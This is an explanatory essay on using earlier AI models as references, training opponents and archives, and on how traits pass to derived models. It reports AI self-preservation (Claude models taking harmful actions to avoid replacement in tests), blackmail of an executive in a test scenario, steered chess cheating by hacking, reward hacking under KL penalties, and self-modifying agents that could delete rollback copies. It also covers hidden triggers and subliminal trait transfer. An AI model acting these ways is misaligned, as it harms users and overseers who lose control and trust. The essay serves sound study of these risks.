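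A single comparison can flag thousands of features, and people still have to find the few that matter. Anthropic suggests that such a tool might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. That is uncertain, because the researchers had not tried it on any leading model. The version before the withdrawn one also flattered users, so sycophancy might have appeared among the shared features. Any comparison with an earlier version has this weakness, because it shows only what changed.

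### Holding a model close to its reference

An old model can also restrain a new one during reinforcement learning. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward, so that training maximises

reward − β × divergence from the reference model,

where β is the weight of the penalty. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For each answer the new model writes, a program takes the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the reference, and the divergence is the average of these values. It is zero if the two models behave identically.

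Suppose the reference model flatters users in 10% of its answers and frankly advises them in the rest, and the reward signal gives flattery 1 point more. The best compromise between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(1/β):

| Weight of the penalty (β) | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 4 | 12% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% |

A heavy penalty for departing from the reference model keeps flattery near its old level, but it also holds back improvements because it treats all departures alike. It does not push flattery below 10%. If the reference model already has a trait, the penalty helps preserve it.

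The "Dark Triad" results in *Objective Matters* are some evidence that keeping a model close to a reference protects its character. But the penalty for moving away from the reference can fail to prevent reward hacking, for reasons that follow from its formula.

If the reference model cheats with probability q, a new model that always cheats has a divergence of −ln q from it. That is 4.6 for a trick the reference uses once in 100 answers and 11.5 for one it uses once in 100,000. The second trick is a thousand times rarer, but its divergence is only 2.5 times as large. With β = 0.1, the penalty for always using the second trick is 1.15 points, so training still favors it if it raises the reward by more than that.

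The penalty is weaker still when a flawed reward signal occasionally gives an enormous score. Suppose the reference model uses a trick once in a million answers and the new model uses it once in a thousand. The divergence is only about 0.006. If the trick scores 10,000 points, the average reward rises by about 10 points, and almost any reasonable β is too small to prevent the change. A developer can cap the scores or correct the signal, but raising β enough to prevent the trick would also stop the model from learning anything else.

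### A reference that moves

A fixed reference becomes more restrictive as the model improves, so some developers update it during training. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* compares three options for preference training on Llama 3: a fixed reference, a "soft" update that moves the reference slightly towards the current model, and a "hard" update that periodically replaces it with the current model.

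A moving reference allows more learning but can bring biocreep into training itself. In the flattery example with β = 1, suppose the developer trains until the model reaches the best compromise, makes the result the new reference, and repeats:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery with a fixed reference | 10% | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Flattery with an updated reference | 10% | 23% | 45% | 69% | 86% | 94% |

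Each round allows the same small change, but after five rounds nearly every answer is flattering. A developer who uses a moving reference should therefore also test the model against a fixed one.

A method called *Elastic Reset* instead periodically moves the model back towards its starting weights. During training, it keeps a running average of the model's weights in which recent values count most. At intervals it replaces the model with this average, then resets the average to the initial weights. Because each average starts from the initial weights, each reset moves the model part of the way back to them.

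In a simplified example, one weight starts at 0, training raises it by 10 between resets, and each reset sets it to an average that has moved halfway from 0 to the weight's current value. The weight reaches 10 and drops to 5, then reaches 15 and drops to 7.5, then reaches 17.5 and drops to 8.75. It never exceeds 10 after a reset, whereas without resets it would reach 30 after three rounds and keep rising.

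In its developers' experiments, Elastic Reset achieved higher reward with less drift than the standard penalty, without changing the training objective. It limits how far a trait can develop but doesn't remove the cause.

### Who keeps the old models

All these uses depend on someone keeping the old weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gives is research on past models. Another is that some Claude models, in fictional test scenarios, took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other option. It also cites users' attachment to particular models and, more speculatively, the welfare of the models themselves.

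The company also promised to interview each model before retirement and keep the transcripts, but it did not commit to acting on any preferences the model expresses. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement and asked for more support for users who valued particular models.

Preserving a model's weights does not by itself give people access to the model. Anthropic says that storing weights is cheap, but that the cost of serving models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process. According to The Decoder, Anthropic made an exception to its usual complete shutdown for Opus 3 because the model was popular, and made no similar promise for later models.

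The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the promise but noted that it lasts only as long as the company exists. He suggested that Anthropic could arrange for someone else to take over the weights after that. The promise is also incomplete for rollback because it covers released models but not the checkpoints saved between them, which a developer needs to find where a trait began. The weights also don't include the system prompt and settings that shaped what users saw.

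Outside researchers can download and keep models whose makers publish the weights, but they can use a closed model only while its owner offers it. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it planned to bring that month's GPT-4o improvements to a dated version, but Wu found that it had not. The closest fixed version available to outsiders was therefore five months older than the withdrawn update.

### A dated version that seemed to change

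Researchers use dated names because they expect the model behind such a name to stay the same. Liu (2026) argues in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* that the GPT-4o version dated 6 August 2024 changed within about a month.

In Liu's experiment, a DeepSeek model answered questions using one of 11 strategies, such as working step by step. GPT-4o judged the answers in pairs, and a program made the winning strategies more likely. Liu then measured how much the preferences learned on one kind of task affected another, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 0.5 or more is substantial. In May 2026, eight runs averaged 1.18. In June, eight runs using the same procedure and the same dated model name all gave 0. Liu concluded that the only plausible explanation was an unannounced update.

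Two problems weaken this evidence. Liu sent the requests through a third-party service rather than directly to OpenAI, and that service could have passed them to a different model or failed to return proper judgements. A result of exactly 0 in every run is also suspicious, because it means that two separately trained sets of strategy weights ended up identical. That is unlikely in a process with random choices unless the weights never changed.

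The effect also came back on 27 June, when Liu requested the same dated version through another reseller and got values between 0.95 and 1.25. Liu calls one of these runs a replication on the official API, but writes in the limitations that nobody attempted one. A permanent update by OpenAI would not explain why the effect returned, while a fault at the first service would explain both results. This is a single case, and Liu inferred the update without observing it.

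Researchers can check that an old model is still a fixed standard by saving its answers as well as its name. Before each new comparison, they can ask it the same questions again and see whether its answers have shifted by more than chance allows. They should also have the grader score the saved answers again. If the scores differ, the grader has changed, and an unchanged old model may seem to have become better or worse. Liu recommends repeating these baseline measurements every month and using graders from at least two model families.

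## Past agents kept as training opponents

In games, developers also train the current version of a program against old versions, which it has to keep beating. This practice corrects a weakness of *self-play*, in which an agent (here, a program that plays a game) improves by playing copies of itself. Self-play needs no human examples, and the opponent gets stronger as the agent does. But the agent only has to beat its present self, so it can lose a skill that it doesn't need against this opponent. OpenAI calls this loss *strategy collapse* in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), its paper on OpenAI Five, a program it trained to play the five-a-side video game Dota 2.

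### Going round in circles

Self-play can also go in circles when strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose each new agent learns the best answer to the one before it. The first agent always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Every agent beats its predecessor, so to the developer each one appears to improve on the last. But the fourth agent is identical to the first and loses to the second.

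*Fictitious play*, which G. W. Brown published in 1951, avoids this by answering the average of all past opponents. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and start again with an agent that plays rock. The second agent plays paper. Against an archive of one rock and one paper, paper scores 0.5 on average, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the third agent also plays paper. Against one rock and two papers, paper and scissors both score a third of a point. If agents switch to the newer move whenever there is a tie, the next three play scissors, the three after that rock, the next three paper, and so on. The archive gradually evens out:

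| Agents in the archive | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 15 | 27% | 33% | 40% |
| 60 | 32% | 33% | 35% |
| 600 | 33.2% | 33.3% | 33.5% |

In rock-paper-scissors, no opponent can gain on average against an archive of agents split evenly among the three moves. But each agent still plays a single move, so the newest one is easy to beat on its own.

The agents that answer only their predecessor also play each move a third of the time as they cycle, but this matches the safe mixture only because every win scores the same. If a win with rock counted double, the safe mixture would be a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. The cycling agents would still play a third of each, and a player who always chose rock would gain a third of a point per game against their average. Fictitious play would move towards the safe mixture, as it is known to do in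 any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

### From the hall of fame to a table of results

Researchers who evolve programs by selection faced the same problem, because two competing populations can also cycle through the same strategies. In the 1990s, Rosin and Belew proposed the *hall of fame* as a solution. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* explains that the program stores a copy of the best individual from each generation and draws opponents from this archive with equal probability. Rosin and Belew also tested design choices for such methods on Nim, a game of removing objects from piles in which strategies can beat each other in a cycle. According to *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm*, they found Nim difficult for competing populations to learn, although its strategies are simple to write down.

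A hall of fame treats a feeble early champion and a strong recent one alike. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, let the results decide how often each opponent appears. Their method, *policy-space response oracles*, repeats four steps:

1. Play all the stored agents against each other and record the average results in a table.
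2. Use the table to give each stored agent a probability.
3. Train a new agent against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
4. Add the new agent to the store.

The opponents don't change during step 3, so any ordinary reinforcement-learning method will work there. Several older methods differ only in the probabilities they use. With four stored agents, for example:

| Method | Agents 1 to 3 | Agent 4 (newest) | The agent still in training |
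|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Answering the latest opponent | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fictitious play | 25% each | 25% | 0% |

A fourth method, *double oracle*, calculates the probabilities from the table so that neither player could gain by changing its mixture. Lanctot and colleagues warn that agents trained this way may never meet the strategies this mixture leaves out, so their version gives every stored agent some minimum probability.

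The researchers used a simple game of laser tag to test a faster approximation of the method, which trains a fixed number of levels in parallel and doesn't use the table. Two agents that had trained together on one map scored a combined 30.44 points per game. When the researchers paired agents from separate runs of the same training, the total fell by about a third, to 20.03. On another map it fell by 72%. The agents had adapted to each other's habits rather than to the game. With ten levels of stored opponents, the drops on the two maps were 5.5% and 15%.

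The results in a small poker game were less clear. Agents trained by the new method won more against weak fixed opponents than agents trained by a form of fictitious play. But in the long run, fictitious play produced strategies that were harder for an ideal opponent to exploit.

### A fifth of the games against old versions

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. Every ten training iterations, the program added a copy of the current agent to the pool. Each of the N past versions had a score q, and the program chose among them with probability proportional to e^q. A new version started with the highest score in the pool. If the current agent lost to a past version, that version's score stayed the same. If the agent won, the score fell by

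0.01 / (N × p),

where p was the probability of choosing that version. Dividing by p makes up for the fact that the agent rarely meets some opponents. A version chosen a tenth as often loses ten times as much score for each defeat, so all the versions that the agent always beats lose score at the same average rate.

When OpenAI Five was improving quickly, its old versions soon dropped out of use as opponents. Later, as progress slowed, it trained against a much wider range of past versions. It went on to defeat a professional team and 99.4% of the people who played it online, although the developers had simplified some of the game's rules.

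### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a war game in which players build an economy and an army in real time and see only part of the map. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe training it in a *league*, a stored population of past and present agents from which a program draws opponents. Twelve agents trained at once, four for each of the game's three races. All started from weights trained to imitate human players. The program regularly added frozen copies of them to the league, which grew to almost 900 players in 44 days.

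The agents were of three kinds:

| Kind | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Return to the starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (one per race) | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% old versions it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | At fixed intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter (one per race) | Current main agents, or sometimes their old versions while it is still losing badly | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | Every time |
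| League exploiter (two per race) | All past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | A quarter of the time |

The main agents are the ones DeepMind wanted to use. A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in them, and a league exploiter looks for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Neither exploiter has to be a good all-round player, because it exists to give the main agents something new to overcome.

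Fictitious play wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. Vinyals and colleagues therefore used *prioritised* fictitious play, which makes the probability of drawing an opponent proportional to (1 − w)^k. Here w is the agent's win rate against that opponent and k controls how strongly the choice favours hard ones. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used w × (1 − w) instead, which favours opponents of about their own strength. For an invented league of four past players, with k = 2, the rules give:

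| Agent's win rate against the player | Equal chances | Hardest first | Closest in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 25% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 25% | 76% | 21% |

The rule also detects forgetting. The agent never trains against a player it always beats, but if its win rate against that player falls to 50%, the player returns as a training opponent. The league also ran extra evaluation games to keep the win rates up to date, because otherwise a loss of skill against a player the agent no longer trained against could go undetected.

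Vinyals and colleagues then tested which parts of the design mattered. They used a simpler setting with one map, one race, shorter training and, in the comparison below, only main agents. *Elo* is a rating of playing strength, and the last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training:

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
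|---|---|---|
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest first | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current self, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Adding past versions to self-play raised the agent's rating by only 21 points, which gives it barely more than an even chance of winning a match. But its lowest win rate rose from 46% to 71%. Past versions mostly helped the agent keep what it had already learned, while games against its current self made it stronger.

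Exploiters added more strength than the archive did. Adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. A score for how well the whole league would do against a rival league, if each side chose its best mixture of players, rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

The full league contained about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter and only about 200 that consisted entirely of main agents, counting only cycles in which each player won at least 70% of games against the next. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones. The final versions ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Vinyals and colleagues note that this test did not directly measure whether someone who played AlphaStar repeatedly could learn to exploit it.

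### A test to pass, not a state to restore

A league keeps the new version of an agent and trains it against the old one, so the agent doesn't lose what it has learned since, as it would in a rollback. AlphaStar's training used both methods. Each time a copy of a main exploiter joined the league, the program fully rolled the exploiter back to the weights trained on human games. The frozen copy stayed in the league, so the main agents still had to face whatever strategies the exploiter had discovered.

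A league of past agents corrects an unwanted trait only if the trait loses games, so its effect depends on how the winner is decided. If the earlier GPT-4o had been kept as an opponent and users' clicks had been the score, the flattering version would have won, as it did in OpenAI's user trial. Training against old opponents protects skills that the scoring rewards, but comparing a new model with an old reference model can reveal changes that the scoring misses.

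### Strategies the archive does not contain

If no agent in a rock-paper-scissors league ever tries scissors, all the agents soon play paper. They never lose to an archived agent, but they lose to the first outsider who plays scissors. Go programs turned out to have a weakness of this kind.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by self-play and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that researchers trained to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. In the attack, KataGo's stones form a ring around some of the attacker's stones, and KataGo does not detect that the ring is about to be captured. The attack could succeed even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman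 programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether developers could remove the weakness. In the first defence, KataGo's developer had started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained such rings. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But after further training, which took 8% as much computation as the defence, that attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation of its old strategy. A second attacker won 91% of games with a different strategy, in which KataGo pointlessly gave away two stones.

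In the second defence, which resembled a league, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and its training data included games from all the earlier rounds. By the end, it lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against.

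New attackers could still beat the final defender. The ninth-round attacker was trained with 26% as much computation as the defender, yet it won 42% of games even when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker, which had never played any of the earlier defenders, was trained with less than 5% as much computation and won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. The nine rounds did make the defender harder to attack than the original KataGo at deeper search.

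Every attacker in the nine rounds still used a ring. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but people find them all about equally easy to defend against. The defender had learned to handle each example without learning the general rule, so an archive can contain many versions of an attack and still leave the agent exposed to the next variation. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, and it too lost to ring attacks. They think self-play itself is a likely cause, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may give an agent little reason to explore.

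### When the whole population has the same habit

The original attack worked on several superhuman Go programs, so adding old versions of one program to its archive would probably not have revealed the weakness. If every player in a league has the same habit, none of them loses a game because of it. OpenAI's Dota agents developed such a habit when they began to stay together as a group of five on one of the map's three paths and fight whoever came. This brought quick rewards but gave up the resources on the other paths. The developers noticed the habit by watching the agents and added a rule that was not part of the game, which assigned each character at random to certain paths and penalised it for leaving them. A later test suggested that the agents might not have needed the rule.

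AlphaStar's developers used human play as their outside standard. Training penalised agents for departing from the choices of a model trained on human games, much as reference models are used in training language models. In the simplified tests, an agent with no human data reached a rating of 149. Starting from the human-trained weights raised the rating to 1,020, and adding the penalty raised it to 1,400. The human-trained model kept available a variety of strategies that the agents would have been very unlikely to find by themselves.

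### What a large archive costs

The number of match-ups grows faster than the number of agents. With K stored agents per player and n players, the table of results that Lanctot and colleagues describe has K^n entries. Ten agents per player in a two-player game give 100 entries, while 100 per player in a three-player game give a million. AlphaStar's 900 or so players formed about 400,000 pairs, and each of its twelve learning agents ran 16,000 matches at once.

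Weak opponents waste training even when the archive is small. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared the two approaches in a card game where players can't see each other's hands. Agents that trained against their current selves did better than agents that trained against saved checkpoints on all three win rates the paper reports:

| Learning method | Against the current self | Against saved checkpoints |
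|---|---|---|
| PPO | 90.1%, 64.8%, 43.5% | 88.7%, 61.6%, 40.6% |
| Monte Carlo Q | 80.5%, 50.2%, 32.5% | 75.4%, 44.1%, 28.8% |

The paper's explanation is that old checkpoints make mistakes the agent has already learned to exploit, so training against them teaches it little. This fits AlphaStar's results, where agents that trained against all past versions equally had a low rating. However, the win rates measure strength, while the main benefit of old opponents in AlphaStar's tests was that agents forgot less.

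A developer can limit the waste by choosing recent versions more often. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) keeps a pool of past versions and picks one at the start of each game. The latest version has a fixed probability of being picked, and the others share the rest equally. In a pool of five, if the latest version has a probability of 60%, each older one has 10%. The opponent stays the same throughout a game, which makes learning more stable than playing against a copy that keeps changing.

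### Language models that play their own earlier versions

Some recent work applies the same ideas to language models, with much smaller archives or none. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) addresses a shortage of training data rather than forgetting, and uses one model in two roles. A special prompt makes the model a challenger that writes increasingly difficult instructions, which the same model then tries to carry out. Both roles always use the current weights, so no old version takes part.

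*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) trained a language model on a repeated game between a seeker and a hider. In one experiment, the model trained against a frozen copy of its starting version. In 50-round matches after this training, it earned about 27 points against a player that follows a simple rule, roughly broke even against a stronger test opponent, and lost 10 to 12 points to GPT-5.4. Its results did not improve steadily across six checkpoints.

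In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the frozen opponent with the model's previous version before each of three blocks of training. By the end, when the model played itself, it won 17 points per match as the seeker and lost 17 as the hider, compared with 6.8 at the start. These scores show only that seeking had gained an advantage over hiding. They are little evidence of overall strength, because one side's gain in this game is always the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, training against only the previous version makes strategies cycle, and three blocks are too few to show whether that happened here.

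### Archives of agents that rewrite themselves

Other systems keep old agents as starting points for new ones. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) starts with a single coding agent, a program that writes and edits software, and lets it change its own code. In each round, the system picks parents from an archive, has them modify themselves and tests the results. If one line of agents stops improving, the search can continue from an older agent on another branch. This is closer to rollback than a league is, because development resumes from old agents, but the newer ones also stay in the archive.

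An agent enters the archive only if its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase, since otherwise it could not modify itself further. An agent with an unwanted habit could pass this test, and the system could later choose it as a parent. To correct a trait using the archive, a developer would have to add a test for the trait and remove the descendants of any agent that failed it.

Choosing parents is also difficult because an agent's own results may not show how good its descendants will be. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges *clades*, each made up of an agent and all its descendants. The frozen bacteria described earlier likewise differed in their potential to evolve citrate use.

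The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change its rules for keeping agents and choosing parents, though its developers suggest allowing this in future. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can already edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. An agent that could also edit the rules of its archive could delete the old versions needed for a rollback, so a developer should keep separate copies of them that the agent cannot change.

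## How traits pass to models derived from the parent

The sixth premise of the case for rollback fails if other models have already acquired the trait from the faulty version. This can happen when a developer fine-tunes the faulty model, merges it with others, trains a student model on its outputs, or uses it to write or judge some of another model's training examples.

### Fine-tuning and merging

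A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its parent, so it starts with all of the parent's traits. With LoRA, the copy even stays intact inside the new model, because training changes only a small correction added to each table of weights:

new table = parent's table + scale × B × A,

where B and A are two thin tables that training fills in. Their shared dimension, the *rank*, limits how many directions the correction can take. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank-8 correction trains 64,000 numbers and leaves the parent's 16 million as they were.

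The developer of a fine-tuned model can't remove an inherited trait by filtering the training data, because the trait came with the parent's weights. The developer would have to train it out, but the relearning experiments suggest that such training often only hides a trait. The surest protection is to start from a parent that lacks the trait.

Merging usually means averaging the weights of several models. If three models come from the same base and only one acquired a trait in fine-tuning, the average contains a third of that model's weight change. The merged model may show more or less than a third of the trait, because behaviour isn't linear in the weights. Averaging doesn't dilute a trait that all three inherited from the base. Merging works only between closely related models, so merged models usually have a common ancestor.

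### Distillation on the parent's outputs

In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's text, or from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, rather than inheriting the teacher's weights. The developer can therefore inspect the training data and remove examples that show the trait. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that such filtering works surprisingly poorly. It studied three traits of Gemini models after supervised fine-tuning: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test.

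In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) reproduced the problem in open models. Gemma 3 27B often expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. Conmy trained Qwen3.5-9B on Gemma's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts, and Qwen's replies then expressed distress too, though less intensely. The trait still passed to Qwen after an AI grader removed all 1,011 examples with any trace of negative emotion. Removing nearly twice as many lowered the average distress score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale, a difference within the variation between runs.

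For blackmail, Conmy used a different pair of models. In a test scenario where an AI system can threaten an executive, Gemma 4 31B did so almost every time. Nemotron, the student, behaved as follows:

| Training data for the student | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None of Gemma's answers | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Gemma's answers, with 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Gemma's answers, with those 844 prompts answered by another model | 8.7% |

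Deleting the suspect examples had no effect, but replacing the answers removed most of the trait. Conmy found the same with political censorship. A filter flagged only 4 of 20,000 examples from a Qwen teacher model as sensitive to the Chinese government. A small Llama student trained on the remaining examples denied about 35% of the documented facts in a test, up from about 1% before training. Adding 660 questions about China with an honest model's answers lowered the rate to about 5%. Deletion probably fails because it leaves the student with no example of how to behave in the sensitive situation, so the student extends the manner of the teacher's other answers to it.

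The teachers and students in these experiments came from different model families, so the meaning of the text probably carried the signal in ways the filter didn't recognise. Conmy mentions early follow-up work that suggests the signal was in the teacher's answers on general politics. Transfer also depended on the student, since blackmail did not pass to Qwen3.5-9B.

### Reused examples and judgements

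A developer may use an older model to produce only part of a training set, such as some of the example answers. The goblin habit passed between OpenAI's models this way. OpenAI could search its data for the creature words, but a habit such as flattery has no particular words to search for.

Preference judgements are harder still to inspect, because the model that chooses between two answers need not have written either. In *logit-linear selection*, a technique from Aden-Ali and colleagues, a teacher scores pairs from an existing preference dataset, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The score measures how much an instruction such as "You really love owls" shifts the teacher towards the preferred answer:

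w = [ln P(preferred, with instruction) − ln P(rejected, with instruction)] − [ln P(preferred) − ln P(rejected)].

If the teacher normally gives the preferred answer half the probability of the rejected one, and the instruction makes them equally likely, then w = 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. The program keeps the pairs with the highest scores and trains a student on them. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, applied this method to a small OLMo model and found that the preference for owls could pass to the student even though the teacher wrote none of the text.

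This case is artificial because the researchers selected the pairs to pass on a preference. A judge with an unnoticed preference for flattery would presumably have a weaker effect, but the developer could not find the cause by reading individual answers and would have to know which model had judged them.

### Subliminal learning

Filtering can fail even when the remaining data has no apparent meaning. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and Scientific American notes that the study has since appeared in *Nature*. Their main experiment had five steps:

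1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues short lists of three-digit numbers, such as "192, 437, 362".
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trains on the remaining replies without the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings.

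The student named owls much more often than before. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning. It was strong and consistent in OpenAI's models, but Cloud and colleagues found it for only four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number sequences per teacher and got it to work for more animals. In their best result with Qwen's default system prompt, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

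### The theorem for students that share the teacher's starting weights

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start with identical weights. If the teacher takes a small training step and the student then takes a small step towards reproducing the teacher's outputs, then under suitable conditions the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's, whatever inputs the student is trained on.

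A model with two weights shows why. It multiplies two input numbers by its weights and adds the results. Teacher and student both start at (1, 1), and training on the trait moves the teacher to (1.4, 1.2). The student then trains on a single unrelated input, (1, 2). The teacher's output is 1.4 + 2.4 = 3.8 and the student's is 3.0, a gap of 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight changes by 0.1 × gap × its input, which moves the student to (1.08, 1.16), closer to the teacher on both weights.

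Multiplying the student's step by the teacher's change for each weight and adding the products shows whether the two changes point in opposite directions. Here the sum is 0.08 × 0.4 + 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.064, which equals 0.1 × gap². A square is never negative, so the two changes never point in opposite directions. The same argument holds approximately for a real network as long as the changes are small.

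Transfer fails if the student starts from different weights than the teacher did. A student at (0, 2) gives 4.0 for the same input, so the gap is −0.2 and the step is (−0.02, −0.04), which points away from the teacher's change. Consistent with this, the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model in Cloud and colleagues' experiments.

The theorem only partly explains how traits pass from teacher to student. It covers the teacher's change as a whole, so a single behaviour in the student could still move away from the teacher's. It also covers only one training step, while practical training takes thousands. It assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but a teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt has the same weights as the student.

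*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for how a teacher model instructed to love cats passes that preference to a student trained on numbers the teacher wrote. The instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a nearly constant direction, and training on the numbers teaches the student the same shift. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. Removing the learned direction from a trained student eliminated over half of the preference, but not all of it.

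The signal also seems to be concentrated in a few places in the text. Schrodi and colleagues looked for *divergence tokens*, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that masking those positions in training mostly removed the transfer. A developer with a clean checkpoint could in principle look for these positions by comparing the checkpoint with the faulty model. But two versions of a model also differ in their skills, so masking would remove some of what the student was supposed to learn.

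### Skills, hidden triggers and neighbouring traits

A fondness for owls is harmless, and a single instruction can produce it. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether more complex traits pass between copies of the same model:

| What the teacher had | Training data for the student | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at counting letters (95.2% correct) | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% correct | 59.8% correct |
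| A habit of answering in French when the prompt contains a woman's name | Number sequences | not given | French in 23.5% of such prompts, none with men's names |
| A habit of cheating at chess by hacking the game (every time) | Number sequences | 10.9% of games | 58.3% of games |

The chess result is the most relevant to rollback because reinforcement learning can produce this kind of cheating by accident. In this experiment, though, the researchers imposed it by adding a vector to the teacher's activations. They also trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, which give more information than the text alone. In a harder task, predicting the outputs of a small random network, the student learned part of the function from the probabilities and none from the text.

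These results also limit how much steering can explain. A single vector optimised for the purpose raised letter counting only to 48.8%. For the random network, the best vector matched the student on familiar inputs but did much worse on new ones.

A student model may acquire a somewhat different trait from its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 colours, cities or animals to prefer and measured how much the student's probability of naming each of the 30 rose. A teacher told to prefer emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Across five models and several kinds of data, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 678 of 900 cases.

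Despite that figure, the teacher's own trait showed the largest gain far more often than chance predicts. If gains fell at random among 30 traits, another trait would come first in about 870 of 900 cases. Related traits also tended to rise with the teacher's, so a developer who tests a derived model only for the parent's exact fault could miss a related one. Zhao and Zhong used only teachers and students with the same starting weights.

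### The dispute about the conditions

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. They varied the rank from 1 to 512 and found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. Transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A student trained under a prompt calling it ChatGPT named the wolf in 97.9% of answers with that prompt, but in 0.9% with Qwen's default one.

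Blank and colleagues likewise saw no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models. They found that transfer also required an *adaptive optimizer* such as Adam, which scales each weight's steps separately. Plain gradient descent reached a similar training error without passing on the preference.

Feng and colleagues then showed that much of this came from the training settings. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks, but low ranks need a higher one. With the rate tuned for each rank, transfer no longer peaked at the middle ranks and was strongest at the lowest. With 25,800 examples from a teacher that loved cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. With 500,000 examples, students of every rank and fully fine-tuned students all acquired the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect as adding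 new examples. Plain gradient descent also transferred the preference with 100,000 different examples, but not with 10,000 examples repeated for the same number of steps.

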